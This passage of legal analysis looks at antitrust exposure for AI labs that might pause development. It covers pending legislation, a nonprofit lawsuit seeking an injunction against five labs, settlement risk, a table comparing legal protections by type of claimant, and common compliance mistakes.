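Labs that rely on legislation lose control over the pause, since legislators may choose a longer one than the labs wanted, or none. Legislators have so far proposed duties for individual companies. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes bills that would introduce testing before deployment and require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Such rules could delay several labs at once without any contact between them. The *Noerr* doctrine allows the labs to lobby for these rules together.

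A court could also order a halt. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a state court in San Francisco. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, they claim that the companies violate California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computers. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. The Alliance for Secure AI also supports the Banks-Schiff bill, which would free labs to stop voluntarily.

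The nonprofits may struggle to get such a broad order. If they got one, obeying it would differ from a joint pause because a judge would have imposed the terms after hearing both sides. A lab that ignored the order would be in contempt of court, so no lab would need a promise from its rivals. The five companies' obedience would not be a conspiracy that subscribers could sue over.

A settlement would be riskier. If the five companies agreed among themselves to accept a six-month halt and asked the judge to approve it, subscribers could argue that the order merely recorded a private bargain. *Actavis*, the case about payments to delay generic drugs, shows that settling a real lawsuit can violate antitrust law. Each lab should therefore negotiate separately with the nonprofits and not make its promises conditional on what the others accept.

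### Protections and the claimants they stop

| Protection | Justice Department | FTC | States | Private claimants | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone | No Section 1 case | No Section 1 case, but a public offer to rivals may be an invitation to collude | No conspiracy case | No conspiracy case | Customers may leave |
| Narrow sharing, with rules for meetings and records | Lower risk | Lower risk | Lower risk | Lower risk; exempt if the 2015 Act applies | Lawyers' time; no joint pause |
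| Business review letter | Very unlikely to prosecute; a civil suit remains possible | Free to act | Free to sue | Free to sue | Delay, publicity and disclosure |
| FTC advisory opinion | Free to act | Bound for past reliance if the commissioners issued it | Free to sue | Free to sue | Delay and disclosure |
| New agency guidelines | Less likely to act | Less likely to act | Free to sue | Free to sue | None for the labs, but none issued yet |
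| Research act notification | Rule of reason | Rule of reason | Rule of reason; actual damages | Rule of reason; actual damages | Public notice; does not cover a pause |
| White House accord | Free to act | Free to act | Free to sue | Free to sue | False confidence |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Defence | Defence | Defence | Defence | Needs a federal sponsor and supervision |
| Banks-Schiff bill, if enacted | Defence, but an injunction remains possible | Defence | Defence under most state antitrust law | Defence, which the labs must prove | Years of litigation over motive |
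| Binding legal duty | No conspiracy case | No conspiracy case | No conspiracy case | No conspiracy case | The government or a court sets the terms |

### Common mistakes

- **Signing first and asking later.** A business review letter covers only plans that the labs have not yet carried out.
- **Notifying the wrong thing.** Labs that notify a joint testing project have not protected a pause they agreed alongside it.
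- **Giving a rival advance notice as a courtesy.** A lab that has decided alone to delay a model should tell its rivals when it tells the public.
- **Trusting an official's praise.** It may make the official's own agency less likely to act, but it does not bind a subscriber or a state.
- **Using the lawyer as a messenger.** A lab's lawyer who passes its launch date to a rival has still disclosed the date.
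- **Writing one story for regulators and another for investors.** A lab that calls a pause a safety measure in its request for a letter should not tell shareholders that it will protect profit margins.
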